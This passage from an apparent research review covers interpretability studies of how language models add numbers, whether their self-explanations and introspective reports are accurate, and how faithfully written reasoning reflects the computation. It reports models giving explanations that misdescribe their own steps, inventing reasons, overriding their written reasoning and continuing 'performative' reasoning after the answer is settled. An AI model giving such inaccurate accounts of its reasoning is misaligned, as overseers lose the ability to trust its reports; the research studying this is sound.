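Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix, since a line combined with a circle makes one. The circle with T = 10 turns once every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. It places 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. Their sum, 540°, is the same position as 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, 36 and 59 are at about 130° and 212°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95. This is the clock procedure from modular addition, with circles that suit decimal numbers.

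To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in an activation for the right one. The real activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. An approximation built from just the nine numbers above raised it by 7.21. A polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

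Kantamneni and Tegmark then located the stages in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities but could not isolate that calculation, which is the step that distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm in small networks. The evidence that GPT-J forms a helix for the sum is therefore good, but the evidence that it uses the clock algorithm to do so is weaker.

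Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B also uses ordinary addition for questions that aren't about numbers. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could find the answer by moving six places round it.

Feucht and colleagues searched for the part of the activation that holds the result, using a method related to one that others had applied to Alpaca. When they copied this part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps worked at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence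 that the model uses ordinary addition for month questions, because addition on a circle of twelve would not distinguish 14 from 2. Even when the model named the wrong month for "twenty months after October", the swap could produce the correct sum, 30. This happened in 63 per cent of swaps from month questions that the model got wrong.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 perform most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP only cut it to 86. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's output points to the sum's position on a circle with that period. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers convert a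 sum of 14 to February.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix, even though both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The accounts differ mainly in what they describe. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 0 or 5 looks like a separate rule of thumb, but together with neurons that respond to the other remainders after division by 5, it forms a circle with period 5. The 28 neurons in Llama fit both descriptions. Claude's last-digit path resembles the circle with period 10, and its size path plays roughly the same role as the helix's line and largest circle.

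Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons carry out one procedure or many independent ones. If all the work passes through a single helix for the sum, replacing that helix should change which answer every later neuron supports, whereas if the procedures are independent, some neurons should still support the old answer. The results suggest a mixture. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, they recovered about 75 per cent of the performance. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods working together. Feucht and colleagues could steer Llama's answers by changing its circles, but only after making the circles ten times larger than normal.

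None of these studies found a step that carries a one. However, the open models all read a two-digit number as a single token, so the result may not extend to models that read each digit separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B does this and must need further steps to combine the digits.

### Is the model's explanation false?

Claude's explanation is mostly wrong as a report of the steps that produced 95. It is partly right about the units: the model did combine 6 and 9, but the graph shows "ends in 5", not 15. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the carry or to 3 + 5 + 1. The size path starts from approximations of the whole numbers, not from their tens digits. It also stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path, whereas the tens digit in the school method depends on the carry from the units.

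The changed answers are weaker evidence against the school method than they may seem. If a 9 replaces the 6, the school method also gives 98, because 9 + 9 still carries a one. The change from 1995 to 1998 fits both methods for the same reason. A better test would replace 6 and 9 with digits that need no carry, such as 1 and 2. A model that carries should then answer 83, because 3 + 5 is 8 with no carry, while a model that combines "near 92" with "ends in 3" should answer 93.

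The explanation could also be a justification. "How did you get that?" is sometimes a request to show that an answer is right, and someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may respond with a calculation they never did. Claude's explanation is a valid justification, since each step is correct and together they prove that the sum is 95. Because a justification depends only on the question and the answer, the explanation should stay the same if researchers changed how the model arrived at 95 without changing the answer. It also wouldn't help predict which sums the model gets wrong. The wording counts against this reading, because "I added" and "carried" are statements about what the model did, and most users would take them that way.

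A third possibility is that the explanation is true at a coarser level. The model treats the last digits separately from the rest and then combines the results, much as the school method does. But in causal abstraction, every variable in a coarse description needs a counterpart in the network, and the school method has a variable for the carry. Copying the carry's value from 31 + 52, which has no carry, into 36 + 59 should change the answer from 95 to 85. If researchers found a simple linear map that produced this result reliably on new sums, the school method would be a fair description. So far, the evidence supports only the vaguer statement that the model works out the sum's last digit and approximate size, then combines them.

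Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to add and learns to explain addition by separate processes.

### Reports of injected concepts

One inaccurate explanation doesn't show that models can never report on their own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for saying that a model does so:

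- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The dependence is internal and does not come from the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state and does not merely turn the state into words.

Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 fails the first condition. A report can also meet the first condition but not the second, as when a model correctly describes itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so.

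Lindsey tested the second condition by putting known content into a model's activations. He obtained a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. The model then read a prompt explaining that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and was asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

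Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply biased it towards agreement. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest of its successful answers, such as remarks that a thought felt unnatural.

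In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the transcript as the model's own answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before that answer. Injecting the vector after the answer had no similar effect. What the model said about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, but in the same reply it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

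### Detecting an injection or noticing something odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that detecting an injection requires access to internal state but question what the model detects. In Lindsey's main experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model that detected only that something was odd would have given the same answers as one that detected a change to its activations.

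To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. They couldn't run the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they tested open ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was unusual. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen tended to say nothing had happened.

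They also re-examined experiments in which a model has to predict labels that researchers derived from its hidden states. One experiment used two sets of labels, for how strongly a model held to a fact it had learned and how strongly it held to a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted these labels with 46 and 54 per cent accuracy. A linear probe that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" reached 50 and 55 per cent. The model could therefore have done as well without consulting its hidden states.

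Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. Their results apply less clearly to the test with "bread". An injection makes a model's state more unusual, so a model that only detected unusual states should have disowned the word more often after the injection, but it did so less often. Lindsey also found that injecting an unrelated word did not have the same effect. Still, the model may only have compared the word with its earlier activations, without representing anything as its own intention. Lindsey acknowledges that none of the experiments directly demonstrates the fourth condition.

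Evidence about the mechanism could help settle the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), published two months before the critique, traces detection in open models to a circuit that is absent before they are trained as assistants. It reports that a simple link between injected vectors and a tendency to say yes cannot explain the detections. Removing the activation directions that lead a model to refuse requests improved detection by 53 per cent, so ordinary prompting may underestimate the ability. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want. But the circuit could still be responding to anything unusual, unless it stays inactive when only the prompt is strange.

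Findings also differ on whether models can identify an injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. According to Singh and colleagues, it concluded that models notice an anomaly but cannot tell which concept caused it. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 had to name the concept to succeed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detecting a concept and identifying it rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model could do one without the other.

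### Training models to explain their own computations

If models do not learn from ordinary text to describe themselves accurately, developers could train them to do so directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using tens of thousands of examples whose correct answers came from interpretability experiments. In one task, the model had to predict whether the output would change, and to what, if an activation from one prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of", replaced its counterpart in another, such as "Paris is the capital of". In another task, the model saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and had to predict what it would have answered without the hint.

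The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely correct.

| Model making the prediction | Result of a patch | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without the training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint questions, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. Training thus made a much larger difference than whether the model was predicting its own answers.

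Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. Results from their third task suggest that the advantage may come from having similar internal representations, which a close relative also has. When models described which inputs activate Llama-3.1-8B's features, a judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions at 76.2 out of 100, those of its predecessor Llama-3-8B at 77.0, and those of Qwen3-8B at 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger but has different activations, scored no higher than 74.1.

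The set-up also differs from introspection in the usual sense. For features and patches, the researchers insert the relevant vector into the explaining model's input, so the model doesn't have to observe its own computation as it happens. Training also changes the explaining model's weights, but the correct answers still describe the original model. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against experiments when the stakes are high.

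An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey describes, comes closer to asking a model how it decides. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that these reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

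The question of how the model got 95 from 36 + 59 could be replaced with a testable one, like the questions about patches. A researcher could ask the model what it would answer if the feature for 6 and 9 were replaced with one for 1 and 2, then make the replacement and compare the prediction with the actual answer.

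## Written addition steps: whether each step produces the next

Claude explained 36 + 59 after it had answered, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the answer. Steps that a model writes before answering can help, because once it has written "511 + 30 = 541", later forward passes can use 541. But the model can still read the original question and may compute later results directly from that. Researchers test which source it uses by altering a written step and checking what the model writes next.

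### One altered digit

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to write out its reasoning. They chose sums of two three-digit numbers, which the model might manage without written steps, so it was unclear whether it relied on them. They turned the model's usual reasoning into a fixed template and filled it in for 256 sums. The table shows the steps for 111 + 435, first as normal and then with one digit changed.

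| Step | Standard trace | Altered trace |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 111 + 435 = 111 + 400 + 30 + 5 | unchanged |
| First addition | 111 + 400 = 511 | unchanged |
| Second addition | 511 + 30 = 541 | **6**11 + 30 = ? |
| Third addition | 541 + 5 = 546 | |
| First copy of the sum | So the sum is 546. | |
| Second copy of the sum | In final, output only "546". | |

If the model computes the second addition from the numbers written in the altered trace, it should continue with 641. If it writes 541, it got the result from somewhere else. Kang and colleagues applied interchange intervention accuracy to text by measuring how often the next number changed as predicted.

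The altered digit carried through in an average of 39.3 per cent of cases across the five steps after the breakdown, and in 21.1 per cent for the second addition. At the first copy, the model just has to repeat the result of the third addition, but it repeated the altered number only about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of the cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of the written steps.

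A further test complicates this conclusion. The number 511 appears twice in the trace, as the result of the first addition and as the start of the second. When Kang and colleagues altered only the first copy, the result of the second addition changed in 9.4 per cent of cases. It changed in 21.1 per cent when they altered only the second copy, and in every case when they altered both. The answer shown to the user never changed when they altered only the second copy, but it changed in 99.2 per cent of cases when they altered both.

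The written numbers therefore determine the next step when they agree with each other, even if they are wrong. When both appearances were altered, the trace contained the false statement 111 + 400 = 611, and the model still continued with 641. Altering a single digit makes the trace contradict itself, so the low rates partly measure how the model handles a contradiction.

### How the model continues after an error

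In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model write the rest of the trace. Two people sorted 60 of the continuations into four kinds, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sorted all 3,072.

| Kind | What the model writes | People | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | It points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | It continues from the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
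| Recovery | It adds a step that cancels the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | It continues from the error, then gives the correct answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations came from only five sums, so the judge's percentages are probably closer to the true rates. The judge agreed with the two people on 57 of the 60.

Kang and colleagues count recovery and override as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. Override is stronger evidence of this than recovery. In one case of override, the written steps for 148 + 753 led to 601, but the model then gave the correct sum, 901. In a case of recovery, the altered trace for 252 + 175 began "252 + 500", and the model added "− 325". This repair requires only the 175 from the question, not the final sum.

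Corrections are also ambiguous, because the model may have found the error by checking the addition, as the text suggests, or by detecting that the altered number would not lead to an answer it already had.

### How an edit changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects an edit and then relies less on the altered number. They tested this on the second addition by editing the activations instead of the text. One layer at a time, they patched activations into the original traces from traces in which the altered number is a correct result. In a trace for 111 + 535, for example, 611 is the correct result of the first addition, so its activation should carry no sign of an error.

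Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model continue with the altered result, while patches at earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. Late patches probably fail because the network has already read the number. The failure of early patches is more surprising, since they leave the most layers to use the altered number. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the trace and mark it if it doesn't fit. A patch above those layers would replace the marked activation with an unmarked one.

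They then tested whether an edit changes what the attention heads read. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other sums, with and without an altered digit, and imposed these patterns on the model while it processed the altered traces.

| Attention patterns | Altered digit carried through |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust to the edit | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from other altered traces | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from unaltered traces | 73.3% |

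The altered digit carried through more often when the heads were made to attend to the trace as they would if it were unaltered. Fixing the attention patterns does not have this effect by itself, since patterns from altered traces slightly lowered the rate. Kang and colleagues conclude that the second addition normally depends on the number written just before it, and that altering this number weakens the dependence. The experiment therefore changes the mechanism it is meant to measure.

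The evidence is less clear for some other steps. The model often produced seemingly random numbers at the first addition when it used attention patterns from altered traces. Both kinds of fixed pattern lowered the rate at the first copy of the sum.

It is also unclear how the network marks an altered number. Earlier researchers found a direction in activation space that makes models backtrack in their reasoning. Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1 to 56.6 per cent, while random directions had no meaningful effect. But the activations of altered numbers were not, on average, shifted in that direction, so the direction is probably not the mark.

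### What an unchanged answer can show

The results for GPT-OSS-20B undermine an assumption behind many tests of written reasoning, that a model did not use a step if altering it leaves the answer unchanged. The model may have used the step until someone altered it.

Backup components can likewise hide the effect of an ablation, but they do the same job as the components they replace. In GPT-OSS-20B, a single wrong digit is enough to cause a switch, which affects whether the written steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

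A changed answer is better evidence, although an intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Fixing the attention patterns is also an intervention, so its results can't be assumed to show how the undisturbed model works. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the edit, for example by changing every occurrence of a number, and by studying errors that models make without intervention.

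Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared inserted errors with models' own errors. They inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, the written reasoning ended with a wrong result but the model then gave the correct answer. When the models' own reasoning ended with a wrong result, they gave the correct answer only about 7 to 11 per cent of the time, according to the paper's figures. Part of this gap is expected, because models make their own mistakes mostly on problems that are hard for them. But the gap still suggests that tests with inserted errors greatly overstate how often a model departs from its own reasoning.

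A model can also detect its own errors without correcting them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier given only the text scored 0.59. The researchers could not use the probe's signal to correct the errors, so detecting an error doesn't by itself make the model take its answer from another source.

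### When intermediate results become readable

A different approach is to leave the text alone and look for the moment when each result appears in the activations. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did this with nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper posed the question in its title, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*

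Kudo and colleagues gave the models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed which steps to write, including "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". The researchers trained a linear probe for every layer and token position to read each variable's value. They counted a value as available once a probe recovered it in more than 90 per cent of new problems.

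Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe recovered B in 50.5 per cent of problems and A in only 17.9 per cent. B became available just before the model wrote the 5 in "B = 5", and A just before it wrote the 6 in "A = 6". The order was the same in all nine models. In harder problems with three calculations, all three results became available only during writing. The exceptions were values that needed no calculation, such as "B = 2", which the probes could read immediately, and values the answer did not depend on, which never became available.

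The models may still do some of the calculation while reading the question. Before the models began writing, probes recovered B in 29 to 67 per cent of problems, depending on the model, which is well above chance for a single digit. They recovered A, which depends on B, in at most 26 per cent.

Kudo and colleagues then used patching to test whether the models use the steps they have written. In Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from a different problem. Patching the question had little effect on the final answer, while patching the later written steps often changed it to the other problem's answer. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended strongly on the preceding "B = 5" but hardly at all on "B = 2 + 3", so the model appears to copy the written result instead of recalculating it.

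Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8 per cent of these problems when it had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. A model that can solve problems without written steps therefore doesn't necessarily ignore the steps when they are there.

These results agree with those from GPT-OSS-20B more than the papers' conclusions suggest. In both models, the next number depends strongly on the nearest written result under some conditions. Kudo and colleagues patched activations instead of putting a contradictory number into the text. This may have kept the models from switching to another source. Their title goes somewhat further than their evidence, which shows that the models calculate 2 + 3 at about the point where they write the result, but not how they calculate it.

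### Written and internal carries in Olmo-3

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to examine how training affects the use of written steps. The model is open, and its developers published a version after each stage of training. The first version was trained on example responses, the second also on comparisons between better and worse responses, and the third also with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

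The task was to add two-, four- or six-digit numbers. Olmo-3 writes out the method taught in school, with statements such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". Dalton therefore looked for carries in both the activations and the text.

At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the carry into or out of a column with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy in the first and third versions, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes did little better than guessing this way. Training after the first stage made almost no difference.

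Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the model, using pairs of sums in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no effect. The alignment search that others had used on Alpaca produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases in the first version and 12.5 per cent in the third. Direct patching never produced it in 64 attempts. The model could still have an internal carry that is spread over many positions or stored in a non-linear form. But nobody has yet shown that Olmo-3 carries the one in its internal computation, as it clearly does in its text.

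The written carries do matter. Dalton found that blocking attention to the statement in which the model adds a carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement. The preceding statement usually mentions the same carry, so Dalton then blocked both. The third version's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, while blocking a random pair lowered it only to 78.6 per cent. As with the two appearances of 511, testing one statement alone would have missed most of the effect. The damage extended to other digits, though, so the missing carry may not be the only cause.

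Training mainly improved the steps the model writes. When Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the others, all three answered more accurately with the third version's reasoning. The first version got 96 of 100 sums right with the third version's reasoning and 89 with its own. The third version got 95 right with its own reasoning and 91 with the first version's, so the two versions used the same text about equally well.

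Dalton's most informative test here used ten sums that the first and third versions both answered correctly without reasoning, but that the first version got wrong when it reasoned. Given that faulty reasoning, the first version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the third version seven times. Ten sums is a small sample, but the models mostly followed these errors, which a model had made itself. GPT-OSS-20B rarely followed inserted errors, which is further evidence that inserted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones.

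### Early and late steps

If written steps matter, they need not all matter equally. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered one step of a chain, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The preference is a margin, the correct answer's score minus that of the best wrong answer. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

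NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after the edit) / |original margin|

If an edit reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it increases the margin from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, which means the model favours the correct answer more strongly after the edit. The table gives averages for two of the three tasks.

| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Chains of logical rules |
|---|---|---|
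| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

On the third task, matching brackets, all three models scored below 13. Gemma answered 99 per cent of the logic questions correctly, so its negative score suggests that it could answer them without the written chain. The models also differed on the same logic task, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

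Ye and colleagues report that the effect of an edit peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, at a point they call the reasoning horizon, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. The peaks they list are spread more widely. On word problems, the peak is at step 5 or 6 of 8. On the logic task, it is at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for Llama and DeepSeek, so those two have no later steps where the effect could decline.

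Deleting the later steps also makes any decline hard to interpret. An edit near the end leaves most of the correct chain in place, and the model may be able to answer from that part alone. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can therefore mean either that the model makes little use of a step or that the earlier steps were enough. They suggest replacing the altered step and keeping the rest of the chain, which would separate the two explanations. Without such a test, the evidence that written steps become less faithful as a chain gets longer is weak.

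### Does difficulty explain the differences?

A model needs its written steps less when it can easily answer from the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether this explains when an altered step affects what the model writes next. They took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue writing. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B.

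| Problem set | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answer after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the problems were for the model, the more often it followed the altered step. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A model with special training in reasoning showed it less strongly and followed fewer errors overall. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of edit.

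How often editing the written reasoning leads to a wrong answer seems to depend on the kind of edit. On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, altering numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases. When Jia and Mu instead inserted misleading statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer was correct, the rate was only 19 to 24 per cent on the benchmark's three computational tasks, which include multi-step arithmetic.

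GPT-OSS-20B probably followed inserted errors to wrong answers so rarely because it can add three-digit numbers easily. But difficulty can't explain why the same sums gave a rate of 21 per cent when one appearance of 511 was altered and 100 per cent when both were. It also can't explain why Olmo-3 followed faulty reasoning on sums it could solve without any reasoning.

The results for Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K also differ even when difficulty is roughly the same. Ye and colleagues found that altering a step removed well over half of the model's preference for the correct answer, while Jia and Mu found that it almost never led to a wrong answer. This is most likely because Ye and colleagues measured the preference right after the altered step, whereas Jia and Mu let the model write more steps, in which it could correct the error.

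A model therefore seems to get its next number from several sources, including the nearest written result, earlier statements in the text and the question itself. Difficulty affects how much it can get from the question alone, and contradictions affect how far it relies on the text. These studies did not vary difficulty and contradictions together. A follow-up could repeat the experiment with 511 on sums of three, six and nine digits, altering one appearance of a number in some traces and every appearance in others.

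## Long reasoning traces: which written steps matter and what they leave out

GPT-OSS-20B needed a handful of written steps to add two three-digit numbers. On competition mathematics, models that reason at length write hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand. Many of these steps repeat or check earlier work, so it is hard to tell by reading them which ones led to the answer. Something missing from the text may also have influenced the answer. A label such as "checking" may describe a step's wording better than the computation behind it.

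### How much a step changes the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change it makes in the chance that the model reaches its final answer. They count each paragraph of the reasoning as one step. If s is the prompt together with all the steps so far, and a is the next step, then the importance of a is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

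V(s) is the probability that the model reaches the answer when it continues freely from the partial trace s. Q(s, a) is the same probability when the model continues from s with step a added. Reinforcement learning researchers call Q(s, a) − V(s) the advantage of a.

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from every step. If 26 of the 50 continuations that start just before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of the 50 that start just after it do, the step's estimated importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. With only 50 runs, chance alone can easily make two neighbouring estimates differ by 0.1, so the researchers looked for points where the estimates moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it had shifted the probability by more than 0.1.

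Reading a reasoning trace is a poor guide to which steps matter. In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Another step suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checks. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second led the model to a wrong sign in the point's position and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

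Consequential steps are rare. Du and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 180 maths problems from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, only 1.8 per cent of the steps were consequential, and the share was even lower in thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning. In correct responses written without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely steps to be consequential, though many of them had no effect.

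Du and colleagues also measured the share of responses in which the chance of a correct answer stayed above one half from the first step onwards. For the smallest model, turning on thinking mode raised this share from 24 to 61 per cent. Without thinking mode, the share rose from 25 per cent for the smallest model to 39 per cent for the largest. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

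This phrase is easy to misread because the 50 continuations include all the reasoning that the model writes after the first step. A model that always multiplies two long numbers correctly when it writes out the work would have a probability of 1 from the start, even if it could not give the answer without writing. Du and colleagues make a similar point about a step that evaluates part of a logical expression. The model may be unable to reach the answer without that step, but the step's importance is zero if the model would have written an equivalent one anyway. Their measure finds the steps that settled the answer when it was still uncertain, which may differ from the steps that computed it.

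The model usually arrived at wrong answers during the response. It favoured its eventual wrong answer from the first step in only 1 to 3 per cent of wrong responses without thinking mode, and in 12.4 per cent with it. Without thinking mode, the step most often consequential in wrong responses was the statement of the final answer. The researchers think this suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end.

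Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading. They asked models with up to 32 billion parameters to rate every step, and trained further versions on the estimated probabilities. They scored these judges on how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.6 because the estimates are noisy. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the achievable score. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones.

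The judges may have done better on wrong responses partly because a final answer is easy to recognise. On correct responses, they mostly failed to find the steps at which the model turned toward the correct answer, which a reader would most like to identify. Training a larger judge hardly helped, which suggests that the text contains little information about where these steps are. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger than any of these judges, though, and might find more.

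### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, already have their answer before they finish writing their reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways.

- A probe predicted it from the activations. A linear probe on a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which tokens in the trace to weight most.
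- The model itself had to choose an option immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start of the reasoning, but the reader could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The table compares how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means they improved at the same pace.

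| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer that its text does not yet reveal. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of more than 90 per cent before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

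The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS-120B. The measure also compares rates of improvement, so it would be zero even if there were a constant gap between the probe and the reader. Still, the forced answers are good evidence that the models could often have answered the easy questions without most of the text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 per cent confident cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy.

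Boppana and colleagues attribute "performative" reasoning to training that mainly rewards correct final answers. Such training does little to encourage brevity or an early statement of the answer the model favours. This explanation is simpler than the one the word "performative" may suggest, which is that the model is putting on a show.

Boppana and colleagues also examined remarks in which a model says it has changed its mind or realised something. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, these remarks made up 2.0 per cent of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent otherwise. They conclude that the remarks reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports this for responses as a whole, but the remarks also appeared when the probe was confident, and they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's remarks tended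 to come after a shift, while GPT-OSS-120B's tended to come before. A single "wait", like the two self-checks in the geometry problem, is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain or changed its answer at that point.

### Hints that the text does not mention

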